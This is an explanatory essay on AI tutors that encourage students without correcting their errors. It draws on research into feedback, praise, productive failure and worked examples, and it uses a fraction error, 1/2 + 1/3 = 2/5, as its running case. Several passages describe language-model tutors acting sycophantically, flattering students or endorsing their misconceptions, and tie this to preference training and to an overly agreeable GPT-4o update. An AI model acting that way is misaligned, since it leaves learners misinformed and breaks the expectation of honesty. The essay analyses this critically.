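# AI tutors that encourage without correcting: feedback, productive struggle and the rewards that train them

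## Feedback, struggle and how language models are trained

An AI tutor is a program that helps students work through problems by talking with them or commenting on each step. The newest ones run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these models partly on people's judgements of which replies are better. If people like encouragement more than correction, that training could produce a tutor that is pleasant to work with but doesn't correct mistakes. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether students learn less when their mistakes go uncorrected, which psychologists were studying long before language models existed.

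### One wrong answer and four replies

A student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The right answer is 5/6. She has added the top numbers together and the bottom numbers together, as though each fraction were two separate whole numbers.

The mistake is very common. Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013), in *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, tested 439 pupils in French-speaking Belgium. When the denominators differed, 62% of the fourth-graders, who had not yet been taught such sums, added or subtracted this way. So did 22% of the sixth-graders, who had been taught them. Psychologists call the habit whole number bias. Children use whole numbers for years before they meet fractions, and they apply the same rules to both. Marzano Research's *Help students understand why procedures for computations with fractions make sense* (2022), a summary of a US guide for teachers,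 points out that treating tops and bottoms separately gives the right answer in multiplication, which reinforces the mistake because children see the false rule work.

A misconception is a stable false belief that repeatedly produces the same kind of error, and the student may not be aware of it. Pearl, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults’ ability to metacognitively monitor*, describe earlier interviews with seventh-graders who had compared the sizes of fractions. Pupils who made whole-number errors were fairly confident in their answers, though less confident than the pupils who were right.

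Here are four things a tutor might do about the 2/5.

| What the tutor does | Does she get the answer 5/6? | Does she find out that 2/5 is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her the sum is 5/6 and shows why | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| Asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 | No, she has to work it out | Yes, if she sees the clash |
| Lets her carry on and comes back to the sum later | Later | Later |
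| Praises her effort and goes on to the next sum | No | No |

Corrective feedback lets the learner know an answer is wrong and helps put it right, whether by telling, hinting or questioning. Telling her the answer is corrective, as is the question about 1/2 if it helps her see and fix the mistake, and the postponed correction once the tutor gives it. Only the praise on its own is supportive non-correction, an encouraging response after which the learner still does not know that the answer was wrong. The definition depends on what she knows afterwards rather than on tone, so a response can be both warm and corrective, as in "Nice try, and you were right to want one fraction at the end, but look at the size of 2/5."

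The question about 1/2 can fail without anyone noticing. It is meant to show the student that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so they have added something to a half and ended up with less than a half. In the model dialogue that Marzano Research reproduces, a pupil estimates that 1/2 + 1/5 lies between 1/2 and 3/4, then calculates 2/7 by the false method. The teacher asks whether 2/7 is reasonable, without saying that it is wrong. The pupil sees that it cannot be right, because it is less than 1/2, and the teacher then goes over the procedure.

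Real pupils may not notice when a sum is too small. In *Why Sense-Making through Magnitude May Be Harder for Fractions*, Wiese, Patel and Koedinger (2016) use the same sum, 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, to explain why a sense of size should expose the error, but they also report an earlier experiment in which it did not. Fifth-graders judged whether fraction sums were correct. Half of the sums used the false method and came out smaller than one of the fractions added. Even with the sizes drawn for them, the children scored at about chance, apparently because they did not apply the rule that a sum is bigger than its parts to fractions. The 2016 study had 71 sixth- and seventh-graders. Of those who worked without pictures of the sizes, 85% got at least one introductory question wrong, although the text told them outright that a proposed sum was too small. Of those who had pictures, 34% did.

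So a tutor can ask whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, hear "less", reply "Exactly!" and go on to the next sum. Everything said in that exchange is true, but the student still thinks 2/5 is the right answer. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a related point about grading such conversations: in a transcript, gently correcting a student can look much like gently giving in.

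### Withholding, delaying and omitting

People who defend tutors that hold back often fail to distinguish three practices: withholding the answer while making it clear that 2/5 is wrong, delaying the correction, and omitting the correction altogether.

The designers of older tutoring programs had to choose whether to withhold an answer, delay a correction or omit it, so their programs keep these choices fairly distinct. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes software that classifies each step a student takes and shows the verdict "immediately, later or never". Andes, a physics tutor, withholds the answer but still corrects the student. It colours a wrong equation red at once and gives no hint until the student clicks for one. Sherlock, which trains technicians to find faults in aircraft electronics, delays feedback until after the problem unless the trainee is about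 to cause serious damage or injury. It then shows the trainee's steps beside an expert's. VanLehn notes that when a tutor omits feedback entirely, students can go on "in blissful ignorance past their errors" and hand in a wrong solution.

Two terms from education research apply to withholding and delaying. Productive struggle is effort on a problem the learner cannot yet solve, which leads to better learning once the learner resolves the error, with or without help. A student who struggles with 1/2 + 1/3 and leaves believing the answer is 2/5 has not struggled productively, because the error was never resolved. Scaffolding is temporary help, such as a smaller question, that lets the learner take the next step without being given the answer. Andes can provide it in stages. It first points out that an elevator is slowing down, then states the general rule about acceleration, then applies the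 rule to the elevator, and finally tells the student which way to draw the arrow.

When learners get a simple fact wrong, withholding the right answer greatly reduces what they later remember. *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?* (Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 258 people learning 20 words of Luganda, a Ugandan language. After each response in the practice tests, some participants saw the right answer for five seconds, some saw only the word "correct" or "incorrect", and some saw nothing. Everyone took a final test a week later. When participants had made an error in practice, seeing the right answer raised their later recall by 494% compared with no feedback, while seeing only "incorrect" helped no more than seeing nothing. After right answers, feedback of any kind made little difference.

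Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, asked people questions before they read a passage, and found that wrong answers to conceptual questions were more likely to be repeated on the final test than wrong answers to factual ones. Reading the passage did not reliably correct them. Unlike in the Luganda study, telling people only whether they were right or wrong improved results when the same conceptual questions came back. The likely reason is that nobody can work out what a foreign word means from hearing that a guess is wrong, whereas a student who hears that 2/5 is wrong can rethink the problem. If so, a bare "not quite" from a tutor is more useful in mathematics than the vocabulary result suggests.

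It is harder to judge whether delaying feedback helps or harms learning. Some psychologists have argued that delay makes people process the material more deeply and remember it longer. Pashler and colleagues accept the evidence for this in physical skills but doubt it for facts and words. Hays, Kornell and Bjork found in three experiments that people remembered an answer better when they tried and failed to produce it, then saw it immediately, than when they simply studied it. The benefit mostly disappeared when the answer came late. Delay can therefore harm learning, at least in laboratory memory tasks, but a student whose tutor delays feedback still eventually learns that she was wrong.

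### Two kinds of tutoring software

An intelligent tutoring system is a program that follows a student's work step by step and chooses feedback using a model of the subject and of the student. VanLehn describes these systems as running two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop selects a task. The inner loop runs once for each step. It compares the step with those the program can recognise, marks it right or wrong, and may add a hint or a message about that particular error. Many systems also update an estimate of which skills the student has, and the outer loop uses it to pick the next task. A designer who expects pupils to add the numerators and add the denominators can attach an explanation to 2/5 in advance. Systems apply a fixed policy to steps that nobody foresaw. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a program for high-school classes, treats them as wrong, while SQL-Tutor, which teaches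 database queries, treats them as right. The designers set these rules beforehand, so a student's pleasure or annoyance has no effect on whether 2/5 is marked wrong. The approach works well, but only where someone has modelled the subject in detail. In *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, VanLehn concludes that one class of these systems is about as effective as human tutors.

A language model gets its behaviour from training and from a written prompt. In pre-training, engineers have the model predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a conversation between a teacher and a pupil, but it has no consistent way of answering. Preference training gives it one. People compare replies to the same message and mark the better one, and engineers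 adjust the model to produce replies that people, or a second model of their judgement, rate higher. The number that training tries to raise is called the reward signal. It can be based on these ratings, on scores against a written rubric, or on test results in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Finally, the company offering the tutor puts a prompt before the conversation, with written instructions such as "You are a patient maths tutor. Do not give away answers." The prompt steers the replies without changing the trained model.

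A language model tutor does not check a student's answer, such as 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, against a list of permitted steps unless a developer adds that check. Current models can add 1/2 and 1/3, so ignorance is rarely the reason an error goes uncorrected. Whether the reply mentions the error depends on both the training and the prompt. If the prompt tells the model not to give away answers, the model can follow that instruction to the letter by leaving out the correction.

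### The argument in four links

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that preference training encourages it, because raters can reward a smooth conversation over a correct one. They use the term "pedagogical sycophancy" for a tutor that endorses a misconception after the student pushes for agreement. Supportive non-correction is broader, since it can occur even if the student who wrote 2/5 never pushed for agreement.

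1. Learners, or the people who rate replies, prefer agreement to correction.
2. Training on their approval therefore makes models correct less.
3. Errors that nobody corrects reduce learning.
4. A different reward signal would produce better tutors.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The first depends on whose preferences are measured. The people who rate replies for a developer may not be students, and a rater told to check the arithmetic may well mark down a reply that leaves 2/5 uncorrected. Evidence about students' own opinions comes from research on struggle before instruction, where students may give poor ratings to the lesson that teaches them more. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its chatbot model GPT-4o, which was overly agreeable and which the company withdrew, is relevant to both the preference and the training.

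Tests of language model tutors can only partly support the claim that training for approval causes fewer corrections. They measure how often a tutor lets a wrong answer through, but not why. The cause might be preference training, the prompt, or the habits of the human teachers whose words are in the training text. Recordings of human tutors who avoided saying "no" offer a comparison, because those tutors had no preference training. If they also left errors uncorrected, preference training cannot be the whole explanation.

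Researchers have studied whether uncorrected errors reduce learning for longer than any other link in the argument. The evidence includes experiments on feedback and praise, studies of struggle that test how long a correction can wait, and work on the LISP Tutor and the Cognitive Tutor, two intelligent tutoring systems with built-in correction. For language models, the evidence comes from two experiments on agreement and guided correction and from field trials in schools and universities. A serious objection, which Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge, is that strong correction can put some learners off and feedback sometimes lowers performance. This is a good reason to correct gently, but it would justify saying nothing only if discouraged students lost more than misinformed ones, which an experiment can measure.

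Researchers have to measure unassisted performance, meaning what the learner can do later without the tutor, because a student can work out that 1/2 + 1/3 is 5/6 with a tutor's help on Monday and write 2/5 alone on Tuesday. They usually report a tutor's effect in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

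The claim about a different reward signal depends least on the other claims. Even if rewarding approval does no harm, rewarding a tutor for something closer to learning might still improve it. Developers have tried two kinds of substitute. One uses expert judgement and simulated students, which are inexpensive but may not reflect how real students learn. The other measures what real students go on to learn, which is the actual goal, but the data are slow and expensive to collect.

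## Feedback and praise: what the experiments found

Feedback usually improves performance, but it often makes it worse. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) pooled 607 effects from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 SD, which takes an average performer to about the 66th percentile. But more than a third of the effects were negative, and neither chance nor whether the feedback was favorable or unfavorable could explain them.

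Kluger and DeNisi attribute the failures to where feedback directs people's attention. Feedback can make people think about the details of the task, how hard they are trying, or themselves, and it helps less as their attention moves towards themselves. A student who hears that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2 has a fact about fractions to work with. Telling her that she is clever or hopeless turns her attention to herself and teaches her nothing about fractions, so the theory predicts that flattery and insults fail for much the same reason.

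The averages fit this theory. Feedback that included praise raised performance by 0.09 SD, compared with 0.34 SD for feedback without it, and feedback designed to discourage people lowered performance by 0.14 SD. This is weaker support than a new experiment would give, because Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory, which they called preliminary, by sorting studies they had already collected. The studies with praise may also have differed in other ways.

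### What the comment is about

Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, turned a similar idea into what is now the most cited model of feedback. They sort comments into four levels by what they are about. For the student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the levels might look like this.

| Level | A comment on 2/5 |
|---|---|
| Task | "2/5 isn't right. The answer is 5/6." |
| Process | "Before you add fractions, cut them into pieces of the same size." |
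| Self-regulation | "How could you check whether 2/5 is a sensible size?" |
| Self | "You're a natural at this!" |

Hattie and Timperley thought comments about the self were the least useful, because they contain no information about the work and draw attention away from it. They did not object to praise about the work, such as "Good idea to look for a common denominator," which identifies the part of her method the student should keep.

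*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) recalculated the effect of feedback in education from 435 individual studies with about 61,000 participants, whereas the 2007 paper had combined the averages from earlier reviews. The overall effect fell from 0.79 SD to 0.48 SD. About 17% of the effects were negative, a much smaller share than in Kluger and DeNisi's collection, which also included studies from outside education.

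The type of feedback made a large difference. Rewards and punishments, which carry almost no information about the work, had an average effect of 0.24 SD. Telling learners whether they were right, usually with the correct answer, averaged 0.46 SD. Feedback that did this and also helped learners manage their own attention, emotions or motivation averaged 0.99 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 84th percentile.

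The order of these three results is more believable than the 0.99. The results come from different studies of different tasks, and the top category contains only 42 effects. Wisniewski and colleagues categorised the studies using their abstracts, which often contain little detail about what teachers told pupils. Across all the studies, journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 SD against 0.36 SD), which suggests that some weaker results were never published in journals. The 0.24 combines praise with other rewards and with punishments, so it does not estimate the effect of praise alone. An earlier review had reported an effect of almost 12 SD for one of several studies that used music as the reward. Wisniewski and colleagues could not trace that number, and they removed extreme values like it.

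About a fifth of the effects on motivation in these studies were negative, and 86% of those came from uninformative feedback, meaning rewards or punishments. Comments that explained a mistake were therefore seldom what damaged motivation, which is relevant to the worry that correction puts learners off.

### Praise for being clever and praise for working hard

The best-known experiments on praise compare praising a child's intelligence with praising their effort. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) gave 128 American fifth-graders three sets of ten pattern puzzles. After the first set, the experimenter told every child that they had done very well and solved at least 80% of the puzzles they answered, whatever their real score. She then told 41 of the children "You must be smart at these problems" and another 41 "You must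 have worked hard at these problems". She said nothing more to the other 46. The second set was much harder, and she told all the children that they had done a lot worse. The third set was about as hard as the first.

Children who had been told they were smart solved an average of 0.92 fewer puzzles in the third set than in the first. Those told they had worked hard solved 1.21 more, and the rest solved 0.13 more. Before the hard set, the children had also said whether they would next like problems that would let them do well or look clever, or problems they would learn a lot from. Of those praised for intelligence, 67% chose the first kind, compared with only 8% of those praised for effort.

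Mueller and Dweck think that children who hear "smart" after a success learn to judge their intelligence by their scores, including the bad ones. In the experiment, these children blamed the bad result more on lack of ability and were less keen to take the puzzles home. In a second experiment, 51 children answered questions about enjoyment and persistence right after the praise, before any of them had failed, and the groups did not differ. A tutor that tracks only how cheerful its students are after a success would therefore miss the problem.

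The gap between the two praised groups on the last set was well over 1 SD, which is more than Wisniewski and colleagues found for the richest kind of feedback. An effect that large from a single sentence needs to be replicated by other researchers, but Corpus and Lepper (2007) found only two experiments behind the advice to praise the action rather than the person, both from the same laboratory. They also noted that neither experiment had a group without praise. Even the comparison children in the 1998 study were told they had "a really high score".

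Later attempts have had conflicting results. Li and Bates (2019), in *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things*, ran a series of studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. Their close copy of the original experiment found a barely significant effect on the final puzzles (p = .049, where the usual cut-off is .05) and no effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and blame. Two further experiments, with a better comparison group, found no effect of praise on moderate or harder puzzles. By contrast, Parenting Science's *Praise and intelligence* describes experiments with fifth-graders, published by Xing and colleagues in 2018, in which praise for cleverness again led to less improvement after failure. Both teams tested Chinese children, so nationality can't explain their different results.

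Praise for effort did have some effect on physical tasks. *Not all praise is equal*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, summarises an experiment by De Meester and colleagues (2022) in which 176 children succeeded at easy movement tasks and then failed at harder ones. Children praised for their perseverance later chose more difficult tasks than those given neutral praise. But Corpus and Good (2020) point out that adolescents in particular may hear praise for effort as a consolation prize, or as a sign that the speaker thinks little of their ability. A fifteen-year-old who has just scored 2/5 might well hear "Great effort!" that way.

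So the evidence for praising effort and never ability is weaker than the advice's popularity suggests. The advice also doesn't settle the question about tutors that fail to correct. Mueller and Dweck told every child that they had done badly on the second set of problems, so the study compared kinds of praise among children who all knew they had failed. A student whose tutor is supportive but doesn't correct mistakes doesn't know there was anything to recover from.

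### Praise that is too big

Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"*, studied inflated praise, which they define as praise containing an extra word such as "incredibly" or "perfect". In one of their studies, adults read descriptions of children and wrote what they would say to them. About a quarter of the praise was inflated, and the adults gave inflated praise roughly twice as often to children described as having low self-esteem. Parents did something similar when the researchers recorded them giving their own children maths exercises at home.

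The experiment that followed suggests that this is a bad instinct. At a science museum in the Netherlands, 240 children copied a Van Gogh painting and then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter. The note gave their drawing inflated praise ("incredibly beautiful"), ordinary praise ("beautiful") or no praise. The children then chose between copying easy pictures and copying difficult ones, on which they would make mistakes but learn a lot. Children with low self-esteem were less likely to choose the difficult pictures after inflated praise than after ordinary praise, while those with high self-esteem were more likely to. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that inflated praise sets a standard that children with low self-esteem fear they won't meet again.

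The experiment measured which picture the children chose but did not test whether they learned to draw. In a later study of 120 families, Brummelman, Nelemans and colleagues (2017) found that children whose parents inflated their praise tended to have lower self-esteem in the following months. This is consistent with the experiment, although parents may also have been reacting to a decline in self-esteem that had already begun.

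The first part of this work may matter more for language models than the museum experiment does. Well-meaning adults gave the strongest praise to the children it suited least. If people who compare a chatbot's replies have the same instinct, they will tend to prefer the gushing reply when a student seems unsure of herself, even if they don't mean to flatter anyone. This is a guess about raters, since the adults in these studies wrote or spoke praise themselves rather than choosing between replies.

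### The case for going easy on learners

The serious argument for gentle feedback is that if criticism discourages a learner from trying, even an accurate correction won't help. In support of this, Kluger and DeNisi found that discouraging feedback had a negative effect on average, and criticism tends to leave people less interested in a task than praise does. But criticism seems to leave them no less interested than giving no feedback does, and the loss relative to praise is smaller when the criticism includes advice on how to improve. The risk of discouragement is probably greatest for students who have reason to suspect that the critic has already decided they can't succeed.

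Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999), in *The Mentor's Dilemma*, tested this with Black and white students at an American university. The students wrote a letter commending a favourite teacher, for possible publication, and attached a photograph of themselves, so they knew the reviewer would know their race. They later got the letter back with detailed criticism. Among students who received only the criticism, Black students saw the reviewer as more biased than white students did, and they were less motivated to revise. People who defend gentle feedback have this kind of discouragement in mind.

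The researchers also tried several ways of making the criticism easier to take without removing any of it. They tried praising the letter first, and they tried saying that the journal had high standards. The most effective approach was to mention the high standards and also assure the student that, judging by the letter, he or she could meet them. Black students who got this combination responded as positively as white students did. Psychologists now call it wise feedback. Praise was less effective, perhaps because telling students that their letter is good doesn't explain why the reviewer bothered to write so many criticisms of it.

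All of those measures relied on what students said about the reviewer and their own motivation. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested the idea in a school and measured what pupils did. In their first experiment, 44 seventh-graders wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers wrote criticism on it as usual. The researchers then randomly added one of two notes to each essay. One said that the teacher had made the comments because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said only that the comments were there to give the pupil feedback. Pupils could then choose whether to revise the essay. Among Black pupils, 17% revised it after the plain note and about 70% after the high-expectations note. Among white pupils, the figures were 62% and 87%.

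In a second experiment, with new pupils, everyone had to revise, and the wise note led to better final drafts. The effects were again larger for Black pupils, particularly those who trusted their school least. These experiments in effect replicate the 1999 result in a more realistic setting, but Cohen worked on both papers, and the samples are small. With the 44 pupils divided by race and by note, each percentage is based on about a dozen children, so the jump from 17% to 70% could easily shrink in a bigger study.

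None of these experiments had a group whose mistakes went unmentioned, so they don't directly test whether discouraged students lose more than misinformed ones. They do show that a teacher can correct students without discouraging them. The pupils who revised most received the same kind of criticism as everyone else, plus a reason to think it was worth acting on.

Comforting students without advising them may even discourage them. Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012), in *"It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math"*, asked students to imagine getting a low mark in a mathematics course and then hearing from a professor who either consoled them or suggested ways to study. The consoled students thought the professor expected less of them, and they felt less motivated. Because the students only imagined the situation, the study is better evidence of how people interpret consolation than of how it affects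 their marks.

An AI tutor could easily produce a sentence like the one on the wise note. Yeager and colleagues attached the note at random, regardless of what the teacher thought of the pupil, but the pupils believed it came from a teacher who knew them. Students may not believe software that says "I know you can do this", especially if it says so after every sum.

### Praise in feedback from language models

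In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied comments that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for 70 statistics students at the University of Munich. The students took a practice exam, and the model received each answer with the lecturers' solution. The researchers used Hattie and Timperley's levels to code all 276 comments on four of the questions. They subdivided the task level to separate saying whether an answer was right from explaining why.

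The three most common kinds of feedback were an explanation of why the answer was right or wrong (97% of replies), a plain verdict (90%), and comments about the person, such as "Well done!" and "Great!" (68%). Praise took up only 3% of the text. It went far more often to students with full marks than to students with none, though the model sometimes praised incomplete work. When one student missed part of an answer, the model wrote "Good work" but still corrected the student, adding that the answer was only complete when it addressed every part of the question.

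Herklotz and colleagues link the praise to sycophancy and to training on human preferences. Their data can't establish this, because the platform's prompt told GPT-4 to "consistently use positive, motivating language", and a model with no tendency to flatter would have followed that instruction too. Human teachers seem to comment on the person rarely, and seldom without other feedback, although human tutors are polite in other ways.

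In *Beyond Correctness*, the same group (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) had a newer model, GPT-4o, comment in four different ways on each of 179 answers from the following year's practice exam. The table shows how often the comments praised the student and how often they said whether the answer was right. The first row describes the feedback that GPT-4 had given the students through the original platform.

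| Set-up | Praise | Verdict of right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 24% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 19% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, prompt listing the levels of feedback wanted | 13% | 99% |
| The same prompt with one example comment | 73% | 100% |
| The same prompt and example, after extra training on sorting feedback into levels | 12% | 99% |

Adding a single example to the prompt raised the rate of personal praise from 13% to 73%. None of the prompts had asked for such praise, but the example ended with a sentence that could be read as personal praise, and Ippisch and colleagues suspect that the model copied it. Extra training then lowered the rate to 12%. Preference training may still give models a general tendency to praise, but it evidently takes a developer very little work to change how much praise students see.

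The set-up with the most praise also gave a verdict every time, so praise did not replace correction, at least in these comments. The test was easy, because the model was given the right answer and no student argued back, and both models are now old. The coding also recorded only whether a comment contained a verdict, not whether the verdict was true. In the first exam, about 7% of the 2,389 comments contained some kind of error, mostly in replies to wrong answers. Ippisch and colleagues cite research on automatic marking which found that students are particularly harmed when a program accepts a wrong answer, because they have little reason to question the result.

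It is unclear whether students want the praise. In the Munich survey, 93% of those who had used the platform called its comments useful, but the survey did not separate the praise from the explanations. Herklotz and colleagues mention two other studies that did ask about praise. Students in Mandouit and Hattie (2023) rated comments about the person as the least useful kind of feedback, while those in Van Boekel and colleagues (2023) said they still wanted praise to keep them motivated. The same student could hold both views, since she may enjoy praise while knowing that it doesn't help her add fractions.

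## Struggle before instruction, and why learners may rate it badly

Some of the best evidence for holding back comes from lessons in which students try to solve a problem before being taught how. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, designed a version he calls productive failure. Students invent their own solutions and nearly always fall short. The teacher then goes through their attempts with them and teaches the standard method.

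*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) reproduces one of the problems. Three football managers want to sign the most consistent of three strikers, and students have to invent a formula for consistency using the number of goals each man scored in each of 20 years. Statisticians would use the standard deviation, which is also the unit education researchers use to compare effects. The students have never seen its formula, which squares the difference between each year's goals and the player's average, averages the squares and takes the square root.

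Two easy methods, comparing the players' average goals and comparing their best and worst years, each produce a three-way tie. Many groups then look at how much each player's goal total changes from one year to the next.

| Measure | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals a year | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Best year minus worst year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average change from one year to the next | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
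| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The year-to-year method correctly picks Backhand, but it makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right because Arwen's good and bad years alternate. The same totals in a different order would give him a different score, which is strange for a measure of consistency. A student who has run into this problem has a reason to care why the standard formula measures distance from the average rather than from the year before.

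While the students are inventing, the teacher gives no hints and doesn't say whether a formula is right. Students can still find some problems themselves, because they notice when a formula produces a tie or a ranking that looks wrong. The teacher encourages them to keep trying and warns them they may feel frustrated. Kapur and Roll's principle for this phase is that "every answer that can be explained is a good answer". Afterwards the teacher compares the groups' formulas, shows what each one misses, and works through the standard deviation.

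Students get plenty of encouragement in the first phase of the lesson, but no correction until the second. In an interview with Terada for Edutopia, an education website, Kapur said that failure helps students see what they don't know and makes them want to learn, but that a teacher or expert then has to explain the problem and its solution.

### Three experiments in Singapore

In *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011) compared this design with ordinary teaching in two ninth-grade classes at a boys' school in Singapore. The same teacher taught both classes for four 55-minute lessons. One class, of 39 students, spent the first two lessons inventing measures of consistency in groups of three, then had two lessons of instruction. The other class, of 35, was taught the standard deviation from the start, worked through more problems and got homework.

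The inventing groups came up with about seven methods each, and none of them found the standard deviation. On the test afterwards, both classes calculated it about equally well, scoring 8.70 and 8.69 out of 10. But on questions about what was wrong with a flawed measure, the class that had struggled first scored 6.12 and the other class scored 3.01.

The students also rated their engagement on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two classes averaged 3.84 and 3.82. A teacher who relied on the survey would not have known that one class understood the concept much better.

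Kapur and Bielaczyc assigned whole classes to each method, so the classes may have differed to begin with, although a pretest found no significant difference. The questions about flawed measures also favor students who have just spent two lessons producing flawed measures. Two further experiments, with new classes, partly address this second objection. The table shows the scores on the same kind of question.

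| What the comparison class did | Struggled first | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|
| Had ordinary instruction | 6.12 | 3.01 |
| Studied other students' attempts, then had instruction | 4.77 | 3.44 |
| Had instruction that explained ten key features of the formula | 4.44 | 3.55 |

Students who studied other people's flawed measures still did worse than those who made their own, so seeing flawed attempts did not produce the whole benefit. In the last comparison, the teacher explained why the formula looks the way it does, for instance why the differences have to be positive, and the advantage of struggling first fell from about 1.4 SD to about 0.75 SD. Better explanations apparently closed much of the gap, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the experiments used different classes.

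Hints during the struggle do not always help students learn. *Learning from Productive Failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes an experiment with 109 seventh-graders in which a class that got hints and questions while inventing did worse than a class that got none. In a similar comparison by Loibl and Rummel, prompts such as a counterexample to a student's formula led to better inventions but not to better results on the later test. So a teacher can withhold hints for a lesson or two with little harm to learning, at least when all the students will hear the solution soon.

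### Where the benefit shrinks or reverses

Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis, which Kapur and Roll summarise, combined 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Students who tried problems before instruction did 0.36 SD better on understanding and on applying the idea to new problems than students who had instruction first, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. The order made no difference to how well students carried out procedures. The benefit was as large as 0.58 SD in lessons that followed Kapur's design closely.

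These averages may be too high. Sinha and Kapur searched among papers that cite Kapur's own work, which may favour researchers who like the idea. The lessons closest to his design were also mostly the ones in which researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so differences between classes or teachers could explain part of the larger effect. Sinha and Kapur's adjustment for unpublished results raised the estimate to 0.87 SD, although such adjustments normally lower it. Their method relies on the statistically significant results and can overestimate an effect that varies a lot between studies.

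But the benefit has also appeared in lessons that Kapur didn't run. In Chowrira, Smith and colleagues' *DIY productive failure* (2019), the regular instructors of a large university biology course designed the lessons. They compared 295 students who struggled first with 279 who had the course's usual active teaching, a tougher comparison than a lecture. Struggling first worked better, particularly for students with low marks.

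In the meta-analysis, children in second to fifth grade did slightly better when instruction came first. Instruction first also worked better for general skills such as designing a fair experiment. Kapur and Roll suggest that older students are better at using a problem to work out what is wrong with their own solutions, and note that lessons for young children tended to follow the design less closely. There is little evidence outside science and mathematics. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to use the method for three to five important concepts a semester.

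The student who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is therefore a poor candidate for this design. She is probably ten or eleven, she is carrying out a procedure, and someone may already have taught her how. The design also depends on a task that lets students see for themselves that a solution is failing, and many children see nothing odd about 2/5. Telling an AI tutor to let students struggle on every exercise would go well beyond what Kapur has tested.

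### The case for teaching first

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark are the best-known opponents of leaving beginners to work things out. They base their argument in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) on cognitive load theory. People can keep only a few new things in mind at once, and a beginner who is searching for a solution uses up that capacity, leaving little for learning the method. A worked example removes the search by showing every step. For the fraction sum, it would show 1/2 converted to 3/6 and 1/3 to 2/6, then the two added to get 5/6. The student would try a similar sum only after seeing this.

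The theory also predicts that worked examples stop helping as students improve. Someone who already knows how to add fractions has to compare each step of a worked example with what she knows, which takes effort and teaches her nothing. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. It implies that beginners should have instruction first and that more advanced students can try problems first.

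Kapur accepts much of the evidence behind this argument but thinks it doesn't show what happens when teaching comes after learners have tried a problem themselves. Many of the experiments compared teaching with no teaching. In a frequently cited study by Klahr and Nigam, for example, children who learned to design experiments with no guidance or feedback did worse than children who had explicit instruction. Kapur agrees that leaving learners to explore, with nobody to pull their ideas together, is "unlikely to lead to learning", so both sides expect students to do badly if no one ever explains their mistakes.

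Experiments that change only the order of problem-solving and instruction have given mixed results. Ashman and colleagues, in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction* (2019), randomly assigned Year 5 pupils to learn about the energy efficiency of lights in one order or the other. In the first experiment, with 64 pupils, those who had instruction first did better on problems like the ones in the lesson, but the groups did not differ on new kinds of problem. In the second, with 71 pupils and material that required keeping more things in mind at once, those who had instruction first did better on both.

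He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025), in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, tested the two theories against each other with a single biochemistry lesson. Among 367 introductory biology students, who knew little about the topic, those who tried the problems first did better on similar problems later. Among 138 biochemistry students, who knew more, those who had instruction first did better. This is roughly the opposite of what cognitive load theory predicts, and it also contradicts the claim that struggling first helps students at every level. Neither order led to better results on very different problems. He and colleagues point out that even the biochemistry students had probably not learned how to solve this kind of problem, so they may have been beginners in the theory's sense.

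### Mistakes that improve memory

Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of a mistake from everything else that goes on in a classroom. Using pairs of words, Huelser and Metcalfe (2012) found that the benefit of failed guesses reported by Hays, Kornell and Bjork occurred only when the two words were related in meaning. With related pairs, people remembered the second word better if they had guessed it wrongly and then seen it than if they had spent the whole time studying the pair. The participants were unaware that their mistakes had helped them.

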